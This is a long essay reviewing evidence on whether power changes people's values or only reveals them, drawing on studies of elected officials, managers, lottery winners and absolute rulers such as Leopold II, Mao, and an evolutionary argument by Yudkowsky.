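A politician can profit from office without doing anything differently. Albanian municipal councillors receive only symbolic pay and have no formal authority over public hiring or procurement. Yet Imami, Mendola and Uberti (2026), in *The Private Returns to Public Service*, found that winning a seat raised a candidate's chance of having a job 19 months later by about 9 percentage points, and raised earnings substantially. They attribute this to political connections. It may have been mostly employers, rather than councillors, who changed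 their behaviour. In Sweden, where corruption is rare, Berg (2020) found that narrowly elected local politicians gained no money in the short or long run.

Close elections can also show that an apparent effect of office is mostly selection. Members of the Swiss federal parliament hold far more than their share of company board seats. *Do Firms Hire Politicians as Directors?* (Luechinger, Schelker and Schmid, 2025) compared narrow winners with narrow losers between 1931 and 2015 and found that winning explained at most a small part of the excess, because the kind of person who comes close to winning a seat in parliament also tends to get onto boards.

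*Dynamic Returns to Political Tenure* studies close elections to the Dutch lower house from 1848 to 1917. It traces members' extra wealth at the end of life to their first two terms and finds no substantial gain from later ones. This counts against the idea that power corrupts people gradually, since their gains from office should then grow with time. The likeliest explanation for the early gains is that a seat helped members' careers outside parliament.

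More power seems to bring the same person more money, at least in some places. In *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, Chaudhary and Yuan (2021) followed elite Indian civil servants on fixed salaries before and after transfers. The annual growth rate of their assets was 10% higher after a move to an important ministry. Because the study compares the same officials over time, lasting differences in character between officials can't explain the increase. But ministers may choose whom to transfer, and may pick people who are about to become useful.

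### Mayors who can and cannot be re-elected

Wealth studies don't show whether officeholders want money more than they used to, or always wanted it and now see a way to get it. Term limits help distinguish these explanations because they change a politician's incentives without removing any power. Brazilian mayors may serve at most two consecutive terms, so only first-term mayors have a reason to please voters.

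Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used reports from federal audits of how municipalities spend federal money. In the town of Paranhos, auditors found that a rural electrification project directly benefited the mayor's farm. In Itapetinga, the mayor's brother won 12 of 16 school lunch contracts because the calls for bids were posted an hour before the deadline. Ferraz and Finan calculated the share of each town's federal funds that was misappropriated. Mayors who could be re-elected misappropriated 27 percent less than those who could not, a difference of about US$55,000 for a typical municipality.

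Their explanation needs no change in anyone's values. In their model, some mayors are corrupt from the beginning and the rest are honest. A corrupt mayor in the first term can steal an amount *r* now and lose the next election, or behave well and win it. Behaving well is the better choice if

*r* < δ(μ + *E*),

where μ is what the mayor expects to be able to steal in the second term, *E* is the pleasure of holding office, and δ discounts the future. With μ at 100,000 reais, *E* at 50,000 and δ at 0.8, the mayor will pass up a theft of 110,000 but not one of 130,000. In the second term there is nothing left to protect, so the same mayor takes whatever is on offer.

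Second-term mayors can't be re-elected, but they have also spent four more years in power, which may have taught them to steal or made them want to. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who had as much political experience, and the second-term mayors were still more corrupt. Where there was local media or a public prosecutor, however, mayors in the two terms behaved much the same, which is hard to explain if they had simply learned to be corrupt. This doesn't quite rule out a change in values, since a mayor who had grown greedier would also be most likely to show it where nobody was watching.

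In a more informative check, they used a measure that included mismanagement and less visible kinds of corruption, which voters rarely notice and so can't punish. If power had made mayors greedier, these violations should also have increased in the second term, but the prospect of re-election made no comparable difference to them. Mayors seem to have restrained themselves only where voters could see, as we would expect if office let them act on desires they already had. However, some of the hidden violations were probably due to incompetence, which wouldn't necessarily increase with greed.

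Mayors must win two elections to reach a second term, so selection may still play a part. Ferraz and Finan tried to address this by comparing second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election. American state legislatures allow a more direct test. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, followed about 6,000 legislators in states with term limits and compared each one's conduct before and after re-election became impossible. In the published version of the article, they argue that earlier work, including Ferraz and Finan's, could not fully separate incentives from selection.

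Once legislators could no longer run for re-election, they sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. The drop was largest among those who never sought any office afterwards. This suggests that incentives explain the drop, because a legislator who hopes to become a senator still has a reason to work hard, whereas years of power would presumably reduce effort in both groups. Legislators' opinions seem to change less than their effort. Research on the US Congress has typically found that members keep voting the same way after they announce their retirement, although some will have decided to leave long before they announced it.

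### Measures closer to what politicians want

*Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark and colleagues, 2016) compares people in Zambia who had narrowly won an election with people who had narrowly lost one. Both groups played games that measure reciprocity, the habit of returning favours. In a typical game, one player sends money to another, the researcher multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Players usually meet only once and anonymously, so a receiver gains nothing by returning the money. This makes the games a better guide to a person's values than their bank balance or their conduct in office, where almost every favour might be repaid.

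Holding office made the Zambian politicians more reciprocal. This is probably the best evidence outside the laboratory that office changes the person, because comparing candidates who nearly tied deals with selection, and the game removes most of the incentives of the job. But it is hard to say whether the change is for the worse. Politicians need reciprocity to keep a coalition together, and also to deliver what a briber has paid for. A wish to repay those who have helped *me* is indexical, but a completely selfish player would have kept the money. The reciprocity may also be a habit that the politicians brought from the council to the game and would have lost after a year or two out of office.

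Police officers hold a more direct kind of power, since they can stop, search and arrest people. Goncalves and Tuttle (2024), in *Police Work and Political Identity*, linked civil service exam records in the United States to data on voting and campaign donations. Joining a police force made people more likely to be Republicans and to give money to Republican campaigns. Political identity is closer to values than wealth is, and the exam records help separate the effect of the job from differences in who applies. But power over citizens is only one part of the job. New officers also gain colleagues with strong opinions, deal with crime and its victims every day, and have a personal stake in how politicians treat the police.

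The public's expectations of an office can also affect how its holders behave. Switzerland elects both houses of its parliament from the same districts, but the public expects members of the Council of States to put their district first and members of the National Council to attend more to the nation. Stadelmann (2023), in *The Office Makes the Politician*, found that politicians' behaviour shifts to match these expectations. This seems to be neither corruption nor a change in values, since the politicians are doing what the job is supposed to involve.

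### Personality before and after promotion

Most people who gain power over others do so by becoming managers at work. *Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations between Personality and Becoming a Leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2022) uses a long-running German household survey to compare 2,683 people who became leaders with 33,663 who did not. Years before they became leaders, the first group were already more extraverted, open, emotionally stable, conscientious, willing to take risks and trusting of others. These traits don't fit the selection of bad people that Acton's remark about great men would suggest, although the list doesn't include anything like ruthlessness.

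The researchers used the survey to look at the five years before and after promotion, according to *First risk-prone, then self-confident*, an article from the Berlin science park Adlershof. As promotion approached, future leaders became even more extraverted, open and willing to take risks. Afterwards, they became less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious, according to a passage quoted in SC Women Lead's *Two Personality Traits Predict Future Leaders*. Adlershof's *Zur Führung wird man nicht geboren* describes these later changes as a return to the starting level, while self-esteem rose in the long term.

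This pattern shows that the result of a before-and-after comparison can depend on when it starts. Suppose someone scores 50 for risk-taking five years before promotion, 52 in the year of promotion and 50 again five years later. A researcher who starts in the year of promotion will conclude that leadership makes people cautious, while one who starts five years earlier will conclude that it has no effect. The rise before promotion also fits Caro's view that people present themselves differently while seeking power than after they have it. But the bosses of the people surveyed never saw the answers, so they probably weren't just pretending. They may have acted the part at work for so long that they began to describe themselves that way.

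Other panels differ on the details. Researchers who matched newly promoted employees with similar colleagues in two longitudinal studies found a small increase in conscientiousness, which they attributed to the demands of the new role, whereas the German survey shows a decrease. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes*, an Australian study, links such changes to openness instead, and its sample includes people who moved into professional jobs with nobody to manage. A conscientious person may work hard for good or bad ends, so even large and lasting changes in these traits would be weak evidence about values. The lasting rise in self-esteem is more interesting, because people who believe they deserve their position could plausibly come to believe they deserve more than others, though the German results don't show that this happened.

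### Lottery winners and other windfalls

In a 2014 paper that used British panel data to follow lottery winners, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald reported that winners tended to switch their support to the right and become less egalitarian, and that bigger wins moved people further. This suggests that the money changed their values. An earlier survey of 342 American lottery winners, by Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green, found that larger prizes made people more hostile to estate taxes and slightly more hostile to redistribution, but had little effect on their broader views about inequality or what government should provide.

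That narrower pattern is easy to explain without any change in values. Someone who has always wanted to keep her own money has little reason to think about estate tax until she becomes wealthy. She then has a reason to oppose the tax, even though her preference about her own money hasn't changed. The British finding that winners became less egalitarian is harder to explain this way, unless people adjust their opinions about fairness to suit their interests. In that case, a change in interests would lead to something like a change in values.

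Smaller awards may have no effect. *Scientists' political behaviors are not driven by individual-level government benefits* compares winners and non-winners of an American government fellowship for graduate students, 408 people in all. Winning had no clear effect on their party affiliation, their support for science funding or their willingness to donate in an experiment. The winners gained money and prestige, but no control over other people.

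In an experiment that Ryan Dwyer and colleagues reported in 2023, 200 people in seven countries each received $10,000. On average, they spent more than $6,400 of it on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. Much of the rest of that $6,400 went to people they knew, so a good deal of this generosity reflected concern for people with ties to them rather than for people in general. The recipients also knew that the money came from generous strangers, which probably encouraged them to be generous too.

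### Whether richer people behave worse

Seven studies published by Paul Piff and colleagues in 2012 did much to popularise the claim that the rich behave worse than other people. At a crossing in the San Francisco Bay Area, drivers of expensive-looking cars were more likely to cut in front of other drivers and pedestrians. In the laboratory, people who had compared themselves with those at the bottom of society took about twice as many sweets from a jar meant for children as people who had compared themselves with those at the top. Attitudes to greed are closer to values than driving behaviour is, and richer participants viewed greed more favourably, which helped to explain why they were readier to cheat.

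The psychologist Gregory Francis soon objected that seven successes in seven studies were implausible for samples of that size, and suggested that unfavourable results had gone unreported. Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle (2015) analysed large representative surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries. Across eight studies, some with over 30,000 people, those of higher social class were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger share of their income and volunteered more. They were also more trustworthy in a game played for money with strangers. Most of these results rely on self-reports, and richer people may be more inclined to boast about their donations.

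James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021) deliberately misdelivered letters to randomly chosen rich and poor households in a Dutch city, using home values as a guide to wealth. Rich households were substantially more likely to forward the letters. In an earlier version of the work, they also varied what was visible in the envelope, using cash in some and a bank transfer card that was worthless to the finder in others. After accounting for the pressures of poverty and for how much a banknote matters to someone short of money, they found no difference in how much rich and poor households cared about the addressee.

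Junhui Wu and colleagues pooled several hundred studies of class and prosocial behaviour in 2025 and found that higher-class people were slightly more prosocial, so the weight of evidence is now against Piff's general claim. A narrower version may still be true. David Dubois, Derek Rucker and Adam Galinsky (2015) found that richer people broke rules more to benefit themselves but less to benefit others. The experiment that Giurge and colleagues cite found the same pattern for people with power. In the 2015 study, people's sense of power accounted for the pattern better than their sense of status did.

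That last finding illustrates the difference between wealth and power. A person who wins a million pounds becomes more independent, since she can leave a job, ignore an unpleasant relative and hire a lawyer. But she can still barely punish or command anyone unless she uses the money to become an employer or a politician. If Caro is right that people show who they are once they no longer need anybody, independence might be enough to reveal their values. But lottery wins are a weak test of power's effects if people change because others obey and flatter them. Studies of social class are a weaker test still, because nobody assigned class at random, and people who grew up rich also differ from others in their schooling, health and neighbours.

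### Which outcomes moved

The table sets the main comparisons side by side, with the kind of outcome in the last column.

| Comparison | What changed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Winners and runners-up in India (Fisman and colleagues) | Assets grew 3–5 percent a year faster | Gains from office |
| Mayors and runners-up in Brazil (Bastos) | Little on average, large gains under weak oversight | Gains from office |
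| Brazilian mayors with and without re-election (Ferraz and Finan) | 27 percent less misappropriation when re-election was possible | Conduct |
| US legislators before and after their last election (Fouirnaies and Hall) | Less work | Conduct |
| Narrow winners and losers in Zambia (Enemark and colleagues) | More reciprocity | Conduct in a game, closer to preferences |
| US police recruits (Goncalves and Tuttle) | More Republican | Political identity |
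| German employees before and after promotion (Asselmann and colleagues) | Several traits fell back, self-esteem rose | Self-described personality |
| British and American lottery winners | Further right, or only more hostile to certain taxes | Political attitudes |

The outcomes that look most like corruption are the least direct measures of values, and they depend heavily on who is watching and what the officeholder still hopes to win. When researchers measured something closer to values, they found changes, but apart from British lottery winners becoming less egalitarian, those changes don't show a clear move towards selfishness. The researchers did not measure how much officeholders cared about strangers for their own sake, so they could easily have missed a moderate decline in that concern.

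Close elections are also poorly suited to studying secure power, because a politician who has just won by a few dozen votes is among the least secure. The politician faces a strong rival at the next election and so has good reason to behave well. Term limits remove that reason, but they also fix the date on which a mayor becomes an ordinary citizen whom a prosecutor can charge.

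## What the conduct of absolute rulers shows

Some kings and dictators have ruled for decades with hardly anyone able to stop or remove them, so their histories show effects that an hour-long laboratory experiment or a four-year term in local office would miss. But there are few such rulers, they did not receive power at random, and historians tend to write about the most memorable. Their motives are also hard to determine, because courtiers flatter them and survivors often have reason to blame them after their deaths.

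Most absolute rulers were less secure than they looked. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that coups by insiders removed about two thirds of the autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. A dictator who purges his generals may be cruel, or he may be responding to a real risk of being overthrown.

### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was King of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2007) treats Leopold's rule as a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled two countries at the same time under very different constraints.

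In Belgium, Leopold was a constitutional monarch. He twice removed cabinets because he disliked their policies, but he depended on an elected parliament and openly regretted that the constitution limited his power. Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 Leopold backed a large road and railway programme to relieve unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law that barred children under twelve from working and limited older children to twelve hours a day. This record was fairly progressive for its time, though Bueno de Mesquita probably gives Leopold too much credit. Bueno de Mesquita's list of Leopold's reforms includes compulsory primary education, which parliament did not enact until 1914, and the public works of 1886 followed riots in which soldiers shot strikers dead.

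Leopold never visited the Congo, and he ruled it without a parliament. His government set rubber quotas, and the armed Force Publique forced villagers to work to meet them. Its men earned low wages plus commissions on what they delivered, and no law limited their methods. They beat, maimed and killed people who fell short. They also cut off right hands to prove how many rebels they had killed. Because hands brought rewards, they soon took them from people who had never rebelled, including children. A soldier told a Danish missionary that the commissioner had promised to shorten the men's service if they brought in plenty of hands. As many as ten million people may have died, but this is a rough estimate because the country had no census. Disease and hunger probably caused many of the deaths.

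Leopold supported Belgium's child labour law four years after he took over the Congo. This might suggest that absolute power had not made him generally callous, but the Belgian constitution could have kept him from acting callously there. Comparing his conduct in Belgium and the Congo therefore shows how much constraints affected what he did, but it doesn't show that his values stayed the same.

Evidence from before 1885 is more useful. As a young man Leopold studied the profits that the Dutch made from forced labour on Java, and he admired *Java; or, How to Manage a Colony*, a book by an English lawyer. He then spent years trying to acquire a colony of his own. Even before he had the power, he seems to have wanted much of what he later took, which fits Robert Caro's view that power reveals what a person wanted all along.

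Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold's rule of the Congo comes closest to showing who he really was, because there he was free to choose how to govern. That doesn't quite follow, since Leopold may have sincerely cared about Belgians and not at all about the Congolese, in which case his conduct in both places reflected his real values.

To test whether racism explains the contrast, Bueno de Mesquita looks at Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was the same race as his subjects, but he stole enormous sums, allowed widespread torture and was responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. So a ruler can treat the Congolese terribly without being racist. Racism could still have made Leopold's rule worse, and it may help explain why millions died under him and hundreds of thousands under Mobutu.

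### How selectorate theory explains the contrast

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) explains leaders' behavior by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, *S*, consists of everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The theory assumes that all leaders want the same things: to stay in power and, subject to that, to control as much of the country's money as they can.

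1. A leader has to keep the coalition from defecting to a rival, and can do so with private rewards, such as cash and monopolies, or with public goods, such as roads and safety, which benefit everyone.
2. The size of the coalition determines which is cheaper. Suppose a road costs a million francs and is worth 10 francs to each person. If the coalition has 1,000 members, the same million in cash gives each of them 1,000 francs, so the leader pays cash. If it has 500,000 members, cash gives them only 2 francs each, so the leader builds the road.
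3. The ratio *W*/*S* determines how loyal the coalition is. If a rival would choose a new coalition at random from the selectorate, a supporter who defects has a chance of *W*/*S* of getting into it. With a coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of 100,000, that chance is 1%, and few people would risk a valuable place for it.
4. A leader with a small coalition and a large selectorate can therefore buy loyalty cheaply, and decides alone how to spend the rest of the revenue.

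In Belgium, Leopold needed broad support, so he favoured public goods. In the Congo he needed only the support of his hired men, who wanted commissions, so he paid them and kept the rest of the revenue. A thoroughly selfish king would have acted much as Leopold did in both places, even if power had changed none of his values.

The theory explains the Congo better than it explains Belgium. Early in Leopold's reign, only 137,000 of Belgium's nearly six million people could vote. Most working men gained the vote only in 1893, so when Leopold supported the child labour law in 1889, neither the children nor most of their parents belonged to any selectorate. Fear of more riots could explain his support, as could the paternal benevolence that even a hostile biographer saw in his attitude to Belgium's poor.

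Nor does selectorate theory determine what a ruler does with the money left over. As Bueno de Mesquita accepts, a civic-minded autocrat can spend it on good works, and he gives Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as examples. So a ruler's values should matter more when he needs fewer supporters. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found some evidence for this in 2005. They examined 57 national leaders who had died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is close to random, and measured how economic growth changed afterwards. Growth shifted markedly after the deaths of autocrats, especially those without a party or legislature to constrain them, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. If institutions explained everything, it would make little difference which autocrat was in charge. (The autocrats may have differed in competence and beliefs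 as well as in values.)

### Whether rulers get worse the longer they rule

If power gradually corrupts people, autocrats should behave worse over time. In *The Dictator Effect* (2015), Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden found that long tenures were associated with slower growth and worse institutions, particularly in Africa, the Near East and young states. Erica Frantz and colleagues (2020) tracked personal rule, in which a leader takes power from the party and the army and controls appointments and the security services himself. Using a measure that varied from year to year, they found that repression increased as dictators gained more personal power.

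This measure changes within a single ruler's time in office, so fixed differences of character can't easily explain the result, but fear might. A dictator who discovers a plot has reason both to take personal control of the secret police and to arrest more people. Comparisons of long-serving rulers with new ones also allow another explanation. Rulers who are willing to kill their rivals may survive longer, which would make ruthless people more common among dictators in their twentieth year than among those in their first.

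Selectorate theory also predicts that autocrats will get worse even if their values never change. According to Bueno de Mesquita, autocrats are more likely than democratic leaders to lose power in their first year or two, so they have reason to govern as democrats would. Once they have shown their cronies that they can deliver wealth, their risk of losing power falls below a democrat's, and they can stop pretending. If their values instead faded slowly over decades, their conduct would keep getting worse long after they were safe. Historians may be able to see that pattern in a few biographies, but averages across countries don't show whether dictators' values changed or they simply became secure enough to stop pretending.

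### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a neurologist who became British foreign secretary, thinks that holding office changes leaders, and he calls the change hubris syndrome. In *Hubris syndrome*, Owen (2008) identified David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, George W. Bush and Tony Blair as cases. He argued that the syndrome becomes more likely the longer a leader holds power and the more power the leader has. In 2009, he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed criteria for the syndrome after surveying American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years.

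The psychiatrist Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, summarises the criteria. There are fourteen, and nine of them overlap with those for narcissistic, antisocial or histrionic personality disorder. Owen and Davidson considered the other five unique to the syndrome:

- identifying with the nation or organisation so completely that its interests and the leader's own seem identical
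- speaking in the third person or using the royal "we"
- an unshakable belief that a court would vindicate the leader
- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- letting a broad vision of what is morally right replace any concern with practicality, cost or results.

A leader has the syndrome if they show at least three of the fourteen symptoms, including at least one of these five, and developed them after gaining power.

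Several of the criteria describe false beliefs more than new wants. A prime minister who thinks her interests and Britain's are the same may want what is good for Britain as much as ever but be wrong about what that is. Selten also includes contempt for others, which is closer to a change in values.

Owen says the symptoms usually fade when a leader loses power, whereas Selten reports anecdotal evidence that the lack of self-criticism often persists. Both rely on impressions, as nobody seems to have followed such leaders systematically. If Owen is right, most of the syndrome is a response to the leader's situation, since a real change in values should persist after the leader leaves office.

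Another problem is that symptoms must begin after a leader gains power, so somebody has to know what the leader was like before. Selten thinks most people who develop the syndrome must have functioned well earlier, since voters dislike exaggerated pride and contempt. But if Caro is right that ambitious people hide such traits while they are seeking power, a trait that appears in office may only look new.

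Psychiatrists also rarely get to examine the people concerned. In 1964 many psychiatrists publicly declared the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater mentally unfit for office without having met him, and later had to accept that this was political prejudice, according to an article by the Manhattan Institute. Lawrence Freedman (2011), who studies decisions about war, objects that people judge decisions by their outcomes and that poor decisions often have explanations other than mental impairment. If the occupation of Iraq had gone well, Bush and Blair might have kept a reputation for firmness. The psychiatrist Gerald Russell welcomed Owen's work but wrote in *Psychiatry and politicians* (2011) that the description was still at an early stage.

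Some researchers have therefore turned to recorded speech. Selten cites findings that leaders thought to have hubris syndrome use "we" more often relative to "I", and *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* looks for similar markers in the spontaneous speech of Hungarian prime ministers. Transcripts at least let researchers compare a leader's speech with that person's earlier speech. But a prime minister speaks for a cabinet and a party, so some increase in "we" may result from the role.

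Selten also suggests following successful young politicians over time. That would be much better evidence, as long as some of them never reach high office and can serve as a comparison. All four of Owen's examples led democracies and eventually had to leave office, so applying the syndrome to absolute rulers depends on his claim that more power makes it more likely.

### Malice, indifference and error

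Dictators have caused tens of millions of deaths, but we can infer little about what a ruler wanted from a death toll alone. A malicious ruler wants people to suffer. An indifferent ruler wants something else, such as rubber, and does not care that people die for it. A mistaken ruler does not know that his policy is killing people. He should stop when he learns that it is, while an indifferent ruler will stop only when the deaths harm his own interests. By this test, Leopold looks indifferent. He gave up the Congo when evidence of atrocities had become impossible to deny and pressure from abroad and from the Belgian parliament forced him out.

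Even deliberate killing isn't always malicious. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's police executed roughly 680,000 people, many under regional quotas. Stalin intended these deaths, but he may have wanted them as a precaution against imagined traitors rather than for their own sake.

The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1958 to 1962 to industrialise China quickly, is harder to classify. Selten blames Mao's ignorance of agriculture and metallurgy, and gives a range of 15 to 55 million casualties. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was probably about 200 million. The state based its grain purchases on the inflated figures, and these purchases rose from about a quarter of the actual harvest in 1957 to nearly 40% in 1959. It also went on exporting grain.

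Error explains much of what happened up to this point. In April 1959 Mao even wrote to local cadres urging them to report honestly. But that summer, at a party meeting in Lushan, his defence minister Peng Dehuai sent him a private letter criticising the campaign. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a purge that condemned more than three million people as rightists. Officials resumed their harsh demands on the peasants, and deaths peaked in 1960. Mao could no longer plead simple ignorance, because Peng had told him about the campaign's problems. It is less clear whether he knew how many people were dying. The historian Frank Dikötter quotes him as saying in March 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians, including Anthony Garnaut, argue that he was speaking figuratively about cutting the number of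 industrial projects.

Two statistical studies suggest that many of the famine deaths didn't depend on what Mao wanted. James Kai-sing Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) found that provinces took more grain from peasants when their leaders were alternate members of the party's Central Committee, who could still hope for promotion to full membership. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that regions that produced more food per head suffered more deaths, the reverse of what a shortage alone would cause. They attribute a large part of the famine to a procurement system that set quotas from past harvests and couldn't adjust when crops failed. Still, Mao presided over that system, and his purge made it dangerous to ask for a lower quota.

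A smaller disaster in the Soviet Union shows the same failure of reporting under a milder ruler. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev promised that the country would soon catch up with the United States in meat production. Alexei Larionov, the party chief of the Ryazan region, pledged to triple his region's deliveries in 1959, to 150,000 tonnes. He met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, taking animals from peasants and buying meat in neighbouring regions. Khrushchev decorated him. In 1960 Ryazan could deliver only about 30,000 tonnes, and Larionov killed himself. The campaign ruined the region's farms but caused no mass starvation. Khrushchev wanted people to eat more meat, but he believed a report he wanted to hear and so encouraged a policy that left them with less.

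The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from what they tell him, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe calls the dictator's dilemma. Suppose that harvests fail in 30% of years. If officials hide one failure in ten, about 4% of reports of a good harvest are false. If frightened officials hide nine in ten, about 28% are false, so hearing that the harvest was good barely lowers the 30% chance of failure the ruler would have assumed without a report. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin add that an insecure ruler has reason to appoint less competent advisers, because an able one is better at judging when to betray him.

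The calculation also shows why his officials' fear only partly excuses a ruler. A ruler who knows that his officials are frightened should put little trust in good news and look for other evidence. Mao's letter of April 1959 suggests that he understood this. If a ruler punishes the people who bring him that evidence, he is partly to blame for his own ignorance.

### Who reaches the top

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) put more weight on rulers' own personalities. They argue that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history, and that such people often rise to power. They also include Machiavellianism, which together with the other three traits makes up what psychologists call the dark tetrad, as 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* notes. Most of these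 traits make people indifferent to others' suffering, but sadists enjoy it, so only sadism fits the strict sense of malice.

Absolute power plausibly goes to people who were already ruthless, because willingness to kill is more of an advantage in winning a civil war or outlasting rivals in a violent party than in running for mayor. But the most notorious rulers are a biased sample. Historians describe Stalin's personality already knowing that he killed millions, and they write much less about the ruthless men who lost to him.

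In *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) tried to measure personality more systematically. They collected judgments from more than 1,800 scholars on 157 politicians who had competed in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. Fourteen of the politicians were successful right-wing leaders with autocratic tendencies, such as Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Donald Trump. The table gives their average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

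| Trait | 14 strongmen | 143 other politicians | Right-wing politicians among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The strongmen also seemed less agreeable and less emotionally stable. These differences are fairly large, but the scholars may have been rating conduct as much as character. An expert who has read about Rodrigo Duterte's extrajudicial killings will naturally call him callous, but that rating then doesn't help explain the killings. The scholars leaned somewhat to the left, and on average about six of them rated each politician, answering only two questions per trait. A single dimension accounted for more than half of the variation across all eight traits, so the ratings may partly reflect how much the scholars disapproved of each politician.

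Each leader also has only one set of ratings, which can't separate selection from change. Putin had led Russia for most of two decades when the scholars rated him, and he might have been different in 1999. Trump's ratings are more informative because the scholars judged him just after the election of 2016, before he had held any public office. They gave him the highest narcissism score of all 157 politicians. Political power can't have caused that, although decades of running his own company might have contributed.

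Hereditary rulers avoid part of this filter. Leopold inherited his throne, but he sought the Congo, and another king might not have. So even in his case, selection may have affected who came to hold unlimited power.

### Rulers who gave up power

Some rulers have given up power that they could probably have kept. Jigme Singye Wangchuck became king of Bhutan in 1972, at sixteen, and held nearly absolute power for decades. In 1998 he handed most executive power to a cabinet and gave the National Assembly the power to remove a king by a two-thirds vote. He then announced a transition to parliamentary democracy, although many of his subjects said they preferred royal rule, and in 2006 he abdicated in favour of his son.

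Yet around 1990 the same king's government had expelled roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people or pressed them to leave the country. As with Leopold, the king's generosity to people he regarded as his own was a poor guide to how he treated others.

Juan Carlos of Spain inherited Francisco Franco's powers in 1975 and within three years had accepted a constitution that left him a largely ceremonial role. He may have believed in democracy, but he also had a selfish reason to want it. His wife's brother, Constantine II of Greece, had lost his throne after becoming entangled with a military regime, and Juan Carlos might have lost his too if he had ruled as Franco's heir.

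These cases are unusual. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman examined democratisation since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice by those in power could explain at most about a third of cases. In the rest, rulers lost control through mistakes they made while trying to keep it, such as calling elections they expected to win or starting reforms they couldn't stop. Mikhail Gorbachev allowed competitive elections in 1989 to revive Soviet socialism, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed. His refusal to hold it together by mass violence is probably better evidence of his values than the elections are.

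Clinging to power isn't good evidence of corrupted values either. A dictator who retires may be imprisoned or killed by the people he wronged, or by a successor who sees him as a threat. Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency of Chile in 1990 after losing a plebiscite, but stayed on as head of the army until 1998. British police arrested him in London later that year. Other rulers could conclude that giving up power was dangerous, whether or not they valued it for its own sake.

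Rulers can find it easier to give up power when they are safe. The Roman general Sulla had hundreds and perhaps thousands of his opponents killed after he became dictator in 82 BC, then resigned within a few years and retired to the country. He had settled tens of thousands of loyal veterans across Italy, and few people who might have taken revenge were still alive. He gave up absolute power because he no longer needed it, and nothing suggests that he had become kinder.

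## Evolutionary explanations and whether they apply to AI systems

Histories of rulers rarely show whether power changed what they wanted, and even a clear case would leave open why it happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, proposed an evolutionary explanation in October 2008, in an essay called "Why Does Power Corrupt?" He argued roughly as follows:

1. Among our ancestors, a man who gained power and used it to take several wives and feed his own children better left more descendants than a man who gained power and didn't.
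2. Nobody would have supported him if he had announced this plan. He could have lied about it, but people are imperfect liars.
3. A man who honestly believed that the present leaders were corrupt, and that the tribe needed him to replace them, would have been more convincing.
4. Evolution could therefore favour people who are sincere while they lack power and who, once they have it, enjoy it, cling to it and feel entitled to use it for themselves and their families.

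The rebel has no secret plan to betray the tribe. Yudkowsky thinks the rebel is born with a capacity to enjoy power, and doesn't know about it until he has some. He compares this to people's taste for sugar, which evolved because ancestors who sought out ripe fruit left more children, although people don't eat sugar in order to have descendants.

A made-up example shows when this would pay. Suppose an ordinary man leaves 4 surviving children, a failed rebel 3, a ruler who keeps his promises 5 and a ruler who exploits his position 8. Sincere rebels win 30% of the time, and liars, whom others often see through, 15%. The average number of children is then:

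- for a liar who exploits power, 0.15 × 8 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.75
- for a sincere rebel who keeps his promises, 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6
- for a sincere rebel who turns exploitative, 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5.

Only the last does better than staying out of politics, and even he would do worse if sincere rebels won less than 20% of the time. So the explanation requires that rebellions often succeeded or that failed rebels lost little.

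### What this predicts that selfishness does not

A selfish schemer and Yudkowsky's rebel behave much the same once in power, but they differ beforehand. The schemer knows what he wants, and his private letters may reveal this. The rebel's letters would show sincere concern for the tribe, and he would be wrong about how he would behave. Researchers could test this by paying people to forecast accurately what they would do with power, then giving power to some of them at random. Schemers should forecast well, while sincere people should predict better behavior than they go on to show. In the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, many of the leaders broke a standard they had endorsed, but the researchers had asked them what a leader should do, not what they themselves would do.

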